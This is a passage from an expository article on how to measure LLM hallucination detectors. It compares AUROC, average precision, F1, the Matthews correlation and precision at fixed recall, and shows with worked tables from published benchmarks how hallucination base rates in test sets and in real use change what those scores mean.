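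AUROC and average precision diverge more sharply in an appendix. Gupta and Buscaldi had chosen the model layers that the detectors read by finding where hallucinated and factual text differed most. With randomly chosen layers instead, the small network's AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, but its average precision rose from 0.330 to 0.380. The network became worse at ranking tokens overall but better at the top of the ranking, where a user would set the threshold. This result also comes from one random draw, so it is weak evidence about layers, but it shows that whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on the measure.

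### Comparing average precision across data sets

Average precision can mislead when base rates differ, because the score a random detector would get changes with the base rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* tested nine detectors on answers to 4,392 questions about endoscopy images. Five models answered every question, and another model, GREEN, compared each answer with one that experts had verified. An answer with any clinical error counted as a hallucination. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 44.1% to 76.5%, depending on which model wrote them.

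| Detector and generator | Hallucinated answers | AUROC (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag on MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 37.0 | 73.1 |
| Average entropy on Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| ReXTrust on LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 79.9 | 92.2 |
| ReXTrust on Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 91.4 | 88.9 |

RadFlag is an agreement method that samples ten more answers. On MedGemma-4B its average precision is 73%, below the 76.5% that random scores would get. Its AUROC of 37% means it usually gives a correct answer a higher hallucination score than a hallucinated one. Average entropy, which measures how unsure the generator was about each token, has almost the same average precision on Lingshu-32B but is a far better detector there.

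The 2012 paper *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* showed that no detector can reach part of the precision-recall plot. With 76.5% of answers hallucinated, even the worst possible detector, which would rate every correct answer as more likely to be hallucinated than any hallucinated one, would have an average precision of about 55%.

ReXTrust, a probe, has higher average precision on LLaVA-v1.6-7B than on Lingshu-32B, but its AUROC on LLaVA-v1.6-7B is more than 11 points lower. The researchers chose AUROC as their main measure because average precision depends on the hallucination rate, which differs between generators. They note that average precision is still comparable between detectors tested on the same generator.

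*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner check because it uses the same questions with and without a supporting passage. Its detector combines the generator's token probabilities, entropy, and internal states as it writes an answer. The same generator, prompted as a judge, labelled an answer as hallucinated if the reference answer and any passage didn't support it. These labels matched human labels on 94% of 284 answers.

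| Generator and question set | Passage given? | Hallucinated answers | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SQuAD | Yes | 17.1% | 0.839 | 0.562 |
| Llama3-8B, SQuAD | No | 82.4% | 0.810 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | Yes | 8.6% | 0.781 | 0.364 |
| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | No | 74.7% | 0.755 | 0.896 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | Yes | 10.1% | 0.893 | 0.637 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | No | 29.8% | 0.922 | 0.862 |
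| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Yes | 15.6% | 0.856 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | No | 42.4% | 0.894 | 0.891 |

Removing the passages raised average precision by 0.19 to 0.53, while AUROC changed by less than 0.04 and fell on SQuAD. One of the weakest baselines, which uses only the probabilities of the generated tokens, had an average precision of 0.871 on Llama3-8B's SQuAD answers without passages. That is far above HaluNet's 0.562 with passages, but random scoring would have given 0.824 without passages.

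One possible correction is to divide average precision by the base rate, as *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does for predictions of rare medical complications. For Llama3-8B on SQuAD, this ratio makes HaluNet seem much better with passages (3.3) than without them (1.15), but the ratio can't exceed 5.8 with passages or 1.21 without. Another correction is to calculate what fraction of the distance from the base rate to 1 average precision covers. This reverses the order, with 0.47 with passages and 0.70 without, and neither correction makes the two average precisions comparable.

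The same problem affects a headline figure in the HaluNet paper. Of the fifth of answers that HaluNet rated riskiest in the human-labelled set, 96.5% were errors, but Tong and colleagues had built that set to be roughly half hallucinated. Their results imply that the share was about 49% for Llama3-8B's SQuAD answers with passages and about 25% for Qwen3-14B's. Only 8.6% of Qwen3-14B's answers were hallucinated, so even a perfect detector couldn't have exceeded 43%.

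### The dispute over the two areas

Many researchers believe average precision is the better measure when one class is rare, and they often cite Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich's 2006 paper on how ROC and precision-recall curves relate. On a given data set, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other, except where recall is zero. If one detector's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is also above the other's, and AUROC and average precision rank the two detectors the same way.

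AUROC and average precision can disagree about which detector is better when the detectors' curves cross, as they do for the example detector and the stricter one. According to *Resolving power* (2023), average precision then favours the detector that does better at low false positive rates, which is why people often recommend it for data with very uneven classes.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when one class is rare, because people misinterpret specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. A precision-recall plot shows directly that most of the example detector's flags are false at a base rate of 2%, even though its specificity is 0.90.

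McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, accept that precision-recall curves can be informative but reject the idea that the area under them is generally better for comparing models. They start by rewriting both measures in the same form. For each hallucinated answer, set the threshold just low enough to flag it, and note the false positive rate and the share of all answers flagged. Then:

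$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean}\left(\text{false positive rate}\right)$$

$$\text{average precision} = 1 - (1-\pi)\cdot\text{mean}\left(\frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{share flagged}}\right)$$

The base rate is the same for every detector tested on a data set, so comparisons depend on the division by the share flagged. This division gives false alarms more weight near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged few outputs.

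The list of seven answers has two places where a correct answer is directly above a hallucinated one. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.76 to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, swapping any such pair adds the same amount to AUROC, and swapping a higher pair adds more to average precision.

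The choice between AUROC and average precision should depend on which mistakes matter, which rarity alone doesn't determine. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and where misses do serious harm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend average precision where false positives are expensive and only the top-ranked cases will be examined, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests.

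They also found a fairness problem. If one group has a much higher base rate than another, improving average precision tends to improve the detector for the group with the higher rate. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, using average precision to choose among random changes to the ranking made the ranking worse for the 1% group. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew as the rates diverged. If a chatbot hallucinates more about obscure topics than common ones, choosing its detector by average precision could favour one that works well on obscure topics and badly on common ones.

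McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed average precision was better than AUROC for uneven classes. Of these, 167 gave no source, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most commonly cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never said that the area under it was preferable.

Much of the dispute goes away once two questions are separated. Saito and Rehmsmeier were concerned with what a reader concludes from a plot, and McDermott and colleagues with how to choose between models. Gupta and Buscaldi describe AUROC as potentially over-optimistic when classes are uneven. McDermott and colleagues reply, correctly, that an AUROC of 0.90 means the same thing at every base rate. The optimism comes from reading AUROC as a measure of how reliable a detector's flags are. McDermott and colleagues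 concede that this risk of misreading is a real weakness of AUROC as a way of communicating results.

When hallucinations have a 2% base rate and someone has to read every flag, average precision gives more weight than AUROC to the thresholds people would use. It still averages over thresholds nobody would use, including those low enough to catch every hallucination. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest reporting both measures when there is no clear choice between them. In their simulated example of a rare condition, AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32, so either number alone would give a badly incomplete picture.

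### In what sense is AUROC robust to imbalance?

Recent papers on hallucination detection still choose AUROC because the classes are uneven. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, cite its "robustness against class imbalance". They asked whether detectors get worse in languages where the generator does badly, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it didn't match the reference answer.

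AUROC is suited to comparing how well a detector ranks answers in settings with different hallucination rates. Counting every wrong answer as a hallucination, Mistral-7B hallucinated 31% of the time in English and about 86% of the time in Urdu when it named the capitals of places such as US counties. A probe had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and about 0.71 in Urdu, so its ranking was somewhat worse in Urdu. Average precision would have obscured this, since random scores would get about 0.31 in English and 0.86 in Urdu.

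AUROC stays the same if only the proportion of hallucinations changes, as with the copied answers. In practice, a higher hallucination rate usually comes with different questions or a different generator, and the new mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. HaluNet's AUROC rose on TriviaQA without passages and fell on SQuAD. Pooling answers from strong and weak generators can also raise AUROC without making the detector better at checking facts.

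Precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common hallucinations are. If the example detector had the same recall and false positive rate in both languages, its AUROC would be 0.85 in each, but its precision would be 78% in English and 98% in Urdu.

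## What do accuracy, F1 and precision at fixed recall measure?

AUROC and average precision summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a chatbot's operator has to pick one. Accuracy and F1 describe a detector at a single threshold. Both change with the base rate of hallucinations, as does precision at a fixed recall, but recall at a fixed false positive rate does not.

### F1 and the score for flagging everything

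F1 equals twice the number of hallucinations caught, divided by the number of flags plus the number of hallucinations. If we write these counts in terms of the base rate, the number of answers cancels:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi\,(1 + \text{recall}) + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so its F1 is:

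$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

| Base rate | Example detector | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.883 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 0.842 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.593 | 0.182 |
| 2% | 0.239 | 0.039 |

The example detector's F1 falls as hallucinations get rarer because its precision falls. When more than about 78% of answers are hallucinated, flagging every answer gives a higher F1 than the detector does.

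A published F1 is hard to judge without the base rate. On a test set where 60% of the answers are hallucinated, a detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.75, so a detector that scores 0.593 on a set with fewer hallucinations can be the better one.

### Published F1 scores next to the trivial one

*HalluPeer* made most of its test data by having a language model insert errors into human-written conference reviews. Its accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about half of the test reviews contain an inserted error, so a detector that flagged every review would get an F1 of about 0.67. The false positive rates below come from the same figures.

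| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.2 has the best F1 of the models that worked from a prompt alone, but its F1 is 0.01 higher than flagging every review would give. Llama-3.3-70B has half GPT-5.2's F1 because it rarely flags anything. If 2% of reviews contained an error, Llama's F1 would be about 0.09 and GPT-OSS-120B's about 0.04, so their order would reverse, as with the citation checkers.

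When the detectors judged single sentences, about 34% of the sentences were hallucinated, so flagging every one would have given an F1 of 0.51. Three of the four specialised fact-checking systems scored lower, between 0.40 and 0.49.

The detector with about 7% precision on the 1,161 real reviews was also a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. With a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 22.1%, its F1 would be 0.90 on a balanced test set, but it is 0.14 on the real reviews.

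*HalluScan* is a benchmark of six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models. Its author, Ahmed Cherif, defines three naive baselines:

- A random detector gives each answer a random score between 0 and 1.
- An always-positive detector flags everything.
- A majority-class detector gives every answer whichever verdict is more common in the data.

Cherif says the baselines help identify set-ups where a detector fails to beat a trivial strategy, but gives no results for them. We can calculate their F1 from the hallucination rates, assuming the random detector flags scores above 0.5.

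| Question set | Hallucinated answers | Mean F1 of the six methods | Always-positive | Random | Majority-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

On TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, the six methods do worse on average than flagging everything. Some may do better than the average, but the paper's ranking of the best and worst set-ups leaves the F1 column blank. On ARC-Challenge, the methods beat all three baselines, but only 5 of the 200 answers are hallucinated.

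The F1 from flagging everything depends on the hallucination rate, so it has to be calculated with the rate in the data that produced the detector's score. SelfCheckGPT's F1 of 0.342 on RAGTruth is worse than the 0.45 from flagging everything at the advertised hallucination rate of 29.1%, but slightly better than the 0.30 at the 18% that the results imply.

### Choosing the threshold

Some researchers try every threshold on the test answers and report the best F1. This overstates the detector's performance, especially when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector gives random scores to 100 answers, 2 of them hallucinated. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.039. About one time in ten, though, a hallucinated answer will get one of the five highest scores by chance, and a threshold just below that score will give an F1 of about 0.29 or higher.

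Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, describe a winner's curse in picking the threshold with the best F1 on a sample. They proved that when scores carry no information, flagging everything gives the best expected F1 at any base rate. They then simulated such scores and picked the threshold with the best F1 in each run. At low base rates, the chosen threshold often flagged almost nothing, even with a million examples per run.

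Choosing the threshold on a separate validation set, as *HalluScan* does, stops luck on the test answers from raising the score. The chosen threshold may still not be the best one in use if hallucinations are more or less common there than in the validation set, because the best threshold for F1 depends on the base rate.

Suppose a detector's score is an accurate probability that the answer is hallucinated. Flagging one more answer with probability *p* adds 2*p*, on average, to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the highest F1 the detector can reach, as Lipton and colleagues proved, so it is never above 0.5.

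A lower base rate reduces the best F1, but it also reduces the probability that any given answer is hallucinated. Treat the example detector as the lenient setting of an adjustable detector, and the stricter detector from the discussion of AUROC as its strict setting:

| Base rate | F1, lenient setting (recall 0.80, false positive rate 0.10) | F1, strict setting (recall 0.72, false positive rate 0.02) |
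|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| 10% | 0.593 | 0.758 |
| 2% | 0.239 | 0.533 |

Someone who tuned this detector on a balanced validation set would pick the lenient setting, which has less than half the F1 of the strict setting at a 2% base rate.

If 0.533 were the best F1 available when 2% of answers are hallucinated, a detector would reach it by flagging every answer with more than a 27% chance of being hallucinated. Evidence strong enough to give a 27% chance at that rate would give about a 95% chance on a balanced set. A detector that learned its probabilities from balanced data would therefore need its threshold raised from about 0.42 to 0.95.

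Cherif tuned thresholds on one question set and applied them to another. Thresholds from TruthfulQA or Natural Questions gave a mean F1 of 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, about the same as flagging everything. Thresholds from ARC-Challenge gave 0.39 on TruthfulQA and 0.41 on Natural Questions, far below flagging everything. Cherif thinks differences in hallucination rate explain most of this, but the questions also differ, so they may not explain all of it.

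A third option is to leave the threshold at 0.5. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, this gives the highest accuracy. But accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and the probabilities stop being calibrated when the base rate changes.

Obeso and colleagues show that a threshold of 0.5 can greatly reduce how many questions a model answers. When their probe gives any token a score above the threshold, the model stops and declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions without the probe and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right.

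If the probe removed some answers and left the rest unchanged, it stopped 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, which gives an F1 of 0.81. Stopping every answer would have given an F1 of 0.84, because 72% of the original answers were wrong. If only 2% of the answers had been wrong and the probe had stopped the same shares of wrong and right answers, only about 3% of the answers it stopped would have been wrong.

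### Does F1 suit uneven classes?

Researchers often justify using F1 by saying it suits data in which one class is much rarer than the other. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, calls it "particularly useful" for "skewed class distributions".

When hallucinations are rare, a detector that never flags anything can have very high accuracy, but its F1 is 0. F1 doesn't count the correct answers that a detector doesn't flag, so a large number of them can't raise it.

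The claim fails when hallucinations are the common class, as in two of *HalluScan*'s three question sets, where flagging every answer gets a high F1. This happens because F1 treats the two classes differently. Lipton and colleagues point out that the same verdicts can get a completely different score if the labels are swapped so that correct answers become the class to find. They note that this is a problem when both kinds of error are serious.

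F1 also doesn't correct for a test set with the wrong proportion of hallucinations. An F1 score from a balanced test set describes performance when half of all answers are hallucinated. F1 is a reasonable way to compare detectors for rare hallucinations if the test set has about the same base rate as real use and the operator cares equally about precision and recall. The second condition often fails, since a missed drug error and a needless check are rarely equally harmful.

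### Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation

Three other measures try to account for both classes.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct answers that the detector doesn't flag. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

Macro-F1 calculates F1 twice, once with hallucinated answers as the class to find and once with correct answers, and averages the two.

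The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, and a detector that guesses gets about 0. If *q* is the share of answers flagged, then:

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}) \times \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The next table gives each measure for the example detector, and for the two trivial rules at a 2% base rate. The Matthews correlation is undefined when a detector gives every answer the same verdict, so by convention it is set to 0.

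| Measure | Example, 50% | Example, 10% | Example, 2% | Flag everything, 2% | Flag nothing, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.593 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.850 | 0.765 | 0.592 | 0.020 | 0.495 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.308 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Of balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation, only balanced accuracy stays the same across base rates, so, like AUROC, it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong. When hallucinations are rare, a detector that flags nothing still gets a macro-F1 of nearly 0.5. The Matthews correlation falls as precision does, and a detector that flags everything or nothing can't score above 0 on it.

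On the *HalluPeer* reviews, GPT-5.2 has twice the F1 of Llama-3.3-70B, but their Matthews correlations are nearly the same, at 0.21 and 0.20. Both models are only a little better than guessing, and they make opposite kinds of error. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B has a correlation of 0.81. The Matthews correlation would still drop on real data, where hallucinations are rarer. For a detector with Qwen's error rates on the real reviews, it would be 0.80 on a balanced set and 0.24 when 20 of 1,161 reviews are hallucinated.

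Researchers also use macro-F1, which averages F1 over many labels, such as types of hallucination. Lipton and colleagues, for example, built a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set its thresholds to maximise macro-F1. It tagged more than a third of the test articles with "Platypus", a rare term. The system had no useful evidence about that term, and when scores are uninformative, flagging everything is the best way to raise F1. The average hid the problem because results on other terms were good.

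An averaged F1 can be lower than both the average precision and the average recall, which is impossible for a single F1. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a precision of 87.51, a recall of 81.56 and an F1 of 75.39 for its new method on Qwen3-8B, but the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 84.4. All four methods in that comparison have the same kind of gap. The paper defines F1 as the ordinary harmonic mean, so either the reported F1 is an average over many small groups, which the paper doesn't mention, or some of the numbers are wrong.

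### Fixing recall or fixing the false positive rate

A researcher can fix recall and report precision instead of looking for the threshold with the best F1. Precision at a recall of 0.80 is the share of flags that are correct when the detector catches 80% of hallucinations. OpenAI's documentation reports this figure. Like any precision, it holds only at the base rate of the test set.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* infers acceptable precision at 80% recall from ReXTrust's AUROC, which was about 0.80 at its lowest. We can roughly check this by assuming that the scores of hallucinated and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.80 then means a false positive rate of about 0.36 at 80% recall. On answers from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, 74% of which were hallucinated, precision would be about 86%. At a base rate of 10%, it would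 be about 20%, and at 2% about 4%. That inference is reasonable for generators that are usually wrong, but would not hold for one good enough to use in a clinic.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so a reader can use it and the false positive rate to calculate precision at any base rate.

Obeso and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of 10%. Their main test uses LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers, and the detectors judge each name, date or citation separately. Two of the detectors are probes. One is linear, and the other also trains small add-on weights, called LoRA adapters, inside the generator. They compared these with perplexity and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is an agreement method that samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. The last two columns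 below are calculated.

| Detector, with Llama-3.3-70B as generator | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives | Precision at a 10% base rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, LongFact | 0.706 | 0.301 | 25% | 6% |
| Semantic entropy, LongFact | 0.714 | 0.392 | 30% | 7% |
| Linear probe, LongFact | 0.867 | 0.645 | 42% | 12% |
| LoRA probe, LongFact | 0.905 | 0.723 | 45% | 13% |
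| LoRA probe, TriviaQA | 0.983 | 0.949 | 51% | 16% |

The paper doesn't give the share of hallucinated items in the long answers, but the conversion doesn't require it. At a 2% base rate, the LoRA probe would produce about 14 correct flags and 98 false alarms per 1,000 names, dates and citations.

Perplexity and semantic entropy have almost the same AUROC on LongFact, but semantic entropy catches about 30% more hallucinations at this false positive rate. The TriviaQA test is easier than ordinary use because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the generator got right every time or wrong every time.

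Obeso and colleagues conclude that about 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate is not reliable enough for production use. At a 2% base rate, a detector with that false positive rate would have a precision of at most 17%, even with perfect recall. At its recall of 0.723, the LoRA probe would need a false positive rate of about 1.5% for half of its flags to be correct. The reported figures don't show what its recall would be at that false positive rate.

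*The Detectability Gap* (2026) allows even more false alarms. It tests a detector that checks an answer at 31 points as the generator produces it, with a threshold that keeps the total false positive rate at or below 30%. Recall is 66% on TriviaQA, 69% on HotpotQA and 88% on PopQA, three sets of factual questions. At a 30% false positive rate and a 2% base rate, the detector's precision would be about 4% on TriviaQA and 6% on PopQA. The paper says the 30% limit needs checking against local needs and the cost of unnecessary warnings.

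These conversions also assume the test labels are correct. If only 2% of items were really hallucinated, a labeller with the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured for their own labeller would mark about 17% as hallucinated, and more than 90% of those labels would be wrong.

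## How far do test sets differ from the answers a detector meets in use?

A detector's test results are useful to a chatbot's operator only if the test answers resemble the chatbot's own. Test sets usually contain a larger share of hallucinations than real use does, and their answers are often easier or harder to judge than real ones. The precision formula can correct only for the difference in the share of hallucinations.

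### The share of hallucinations in common test sets

In some test sets, the builders chose the share of hallucinated answers. Half of the answers in HaluEval are hallucinations that a model was instructed to write. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of Korean conversations about finance that is also half hallucinated.

Other test sets contain whatever the models produced. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models answer questions, describe businesses and summarise news from supplied documents, and paid people to mark every hallucinated passage.

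Some test-set builders filtered the answers before labelling them. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries that existing detectors disagreed about. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues picked questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations in those answers.

| Test set | Items | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
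| HaluEval, question answering | 20,000 answers | 50% |
| K-FinHallu | 808 conversations | 50% |
| FaithBench | 660 summaries | 56%, 67% or 77% |
| RAGTruth, whole set | 17,790 answers | 43.1% |
| RAGTruth, test portion | 2,700 answers | 34.9% |
| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 answers | 34.8% |

FaithBench's annotators also used the labels "questionable" and "benign" (unsupported by the passage, but true or reasonable), so its share of hallucinated summaries depends on which labels count. Averaged over the ten models that wrote the summaries, the share is 56% if neither counts as a hallucination, 67% if questionable cases count and 77% if both do.

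The single figure for RAGTruth combines models with very different hallucination rates. On the question-answering part, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of 989 answers (4.9%) and Llama-2-7B in 510 (51.6%). The example detector would have a precision of about 29% on GPT-4's answers and 90% on Llama's.

*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) counts 31.0% of question-answering responses as hallucinated in RAGTruth's training portion and 17.8% in its test portion. This explains why Chen and colleagues' published RAGTruth scores imply a lower hallucination rate than the description of the data gives.

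### Hallucination rates in use

Fewer measurements come from ordinary use, and several of them are small. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, hand-labelled 800 answers from real chats. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that look up legal texts and answer from them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) covers three chatbots answering questions about supplied documents, and *RubberDuckBench* (2026) covers coding assistants. For summaries, Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, quote October 2026 figures from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara.

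| Setting | What the researchers counted | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara leaderboard, newest models from four companies | Summaries | 6.5% to 19.2% |
| Legal questions, eight systems (Das and colleagues) | Answers | 8.3% to 48.3% |
| The same legal systems | Claims | 1.2% to 17.9% |
| A Korean financial service in operation (Cho and colleagues) | Answers | 21.9% (estimate) |
| Questions about documents (*Not Wrong, But Untrue*) | 40 answers | 30% |
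| Real chats from 2023 (Ren and colleagues) | 800 answers | 31.4% |
| Coding questions (*RubberDuckBench*) | Answers to 15 questions, averaged over models | 58.3% |

None of the rates for whole answers is as low as the 2% in the worked examples above. Only the rates for individual claims from the best legal systems come close. At the leaderboard's rates, the example detector's precision would be between 36% and 66%, much higher than the 14% it gets at a 2% rate but well below the 89% it gets on a balanced test set.

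Newer models don't reliably hallucinate less. Hobbs and Hinson note that GPT-4.1, from April 2025, has a hallucination rate of 5.6% on the leaderboard, lower than the rates of the four newest models. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 12.1%, higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.0%.

These figures have limitations. The real chats date from April to August 2023, so they come from old models. The document study has only 10 answers from Gemini and 15 each from ChatGPT and NotebookLM. The leaderboard's passages come from existing research data sets, and Bao and colleagues report that some were written to trick models into hallucinating.

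Software also produced some of the labels, and its false alarms can make hallucinations look more common than they are, as with the labeller that Obeso and colleagues used.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker raised 606 flags on answers about heart disease guidelines. Experts found that 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's errors. In the other 87, the answer matched a different source or another version of the guidelines. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have more than doubled the number of hallucinations, although this ignores any that the checker missed.

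### Answers, sentences and tokens

The RAGTruth test portion shows how much the base rate depends on whether one counts answers, sentences or tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives the answer and token counts. The sentence count comes from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which includes RAGTruth sentences that people labelled as supported or unsupported. Those sentences may not come from exactly the same answers that Itkin counted.

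| Unit | Hallucinated | Total | Base rate | Example detector's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 943 | 2,700 | 34.9% | 81% |
| Sentences | 1,269 | 16,371 | 7.8% | 40% |
| Tokens | about 14,200 | about 341,000 | 4.2% | 26% |

The last column assumes the same recall and false positive rate for every unit, which a real detector wouldn't have. If the detector only has to find the first token of each hallucinated passage, the share of positives is even lower. Gupta and Buscaldi found 57 such tokens among 11,914 in a subset of RAGTruth, or 0.48%.

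The legal study measured hallucination rates per claim and per answer on the same outputs. GPT-5 answered 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law, using a keyword search to find the legal text. It made 17.9 claims per answer on average, and 1.5% of the claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Half of those answers contained exactly one.

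If every claim had the same independent chance *c* of being hallucinated, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim among *m* would be:

$$1 - (1-c)^m$$

With 17.9 claims and a 1.5% rate, this gives 24%. The true figure is a little lower because hallucinated claims tend to occur together.

Long answers therefore make a careful model look worse when researchers count hallucinated answers rather than hallucinated claims. With the same search tool, the older Mixtral-8x7B also hallucinated in 20.1% of its answers, but it made only 10.1 claims per answer, and 3.4% of its claims were hallucinated, more than twice GPT-5's rate.

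False alarms add up in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one claim in about 85% of fully correct answers with 17.9 claims. To wrongly flag only 10% of those answers, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.6% per claim.

Detectors that flag individual tokens need an even lower false positive rate. Itkin calculates that in answers of about 120 tokens, limiting false alarms to 1% of clean answers requires a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token. A detector that judges whole answers could be excellent with a false positive rate of 1%, while a token detector with the same rate could interrupt most correct answers.

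### Hard answers and easy answers

Even if a test set had the same share of hallucinations as real use, its correct answers could be harder or easier for the detector to recognize as correct than those it meets in use, which would change the measured false positive rate.

Bao and colleagues designed FaithBench to focus annotators' time on difficult cases. They ran five detectors on ten models' summaries of each passage and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed noisy passages and had experts label the rest.

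Bao and colleagues then tested 12 detectors on the selected summaries. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, where guessing gets 50%. But the 12 included the five used to select the summaries, and whenever those five disagree on a summary, at least one of them must be wrong. Much of the poor performance therefore comes from the selection. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for challenging samples and may not hold for summaries in general.

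An invented split of the example detector's results shows how strong this effect can be. At a 2% base rate, the detector wrongly flags 98 of 980 correct answers. In this split, 300 of the 980 are hard to judge and account for 90 of the false alarms, and the other 680 are easy and account for 8. The forecasts below keep recall at 0.80.

| Correct answers in the test set | False positive rate | Forecast precision at a 2% base rate |
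|---|---|---|
| Only the 300 hard ones | 0.30 | 5% |
| All 980 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Only the 680 easy ones | 0.012 | 58% |

The 14% figure is correct for this detector in use, but testing it on either of the other two sets would give a badly misleading result.

The correct answers in K-FinHallu are probably fairly easy for a detector to judge. GPT-4o wrote them from a passage known to contain the answer, with the relevant text pointed out to it. Cho and colleagues then discarded about a quarter of the conversations because another model gave them low scores, and people reviewed and corrected the rest. This process tends to remove the vague or half-right answers that are common in a live service.

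Real chats are a better guide, though Ren and colleagues filtered theirs too. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions, and left out groups of chats that mostly asked for stories or code, because those are hard to label. They tested six language models as detectors without giving them any outside information. Qwen-3-32B had the best F1, 0.64. It caught 65% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the correct ones. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.48. If 2% of answers were hallucinated and these rates held, Qwen's precision would be about 7%.

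### What existing benchmarks lack

Chen and colleagues listed seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally
- test labels checked by people
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradicted and unsupported statements
- answers from several models
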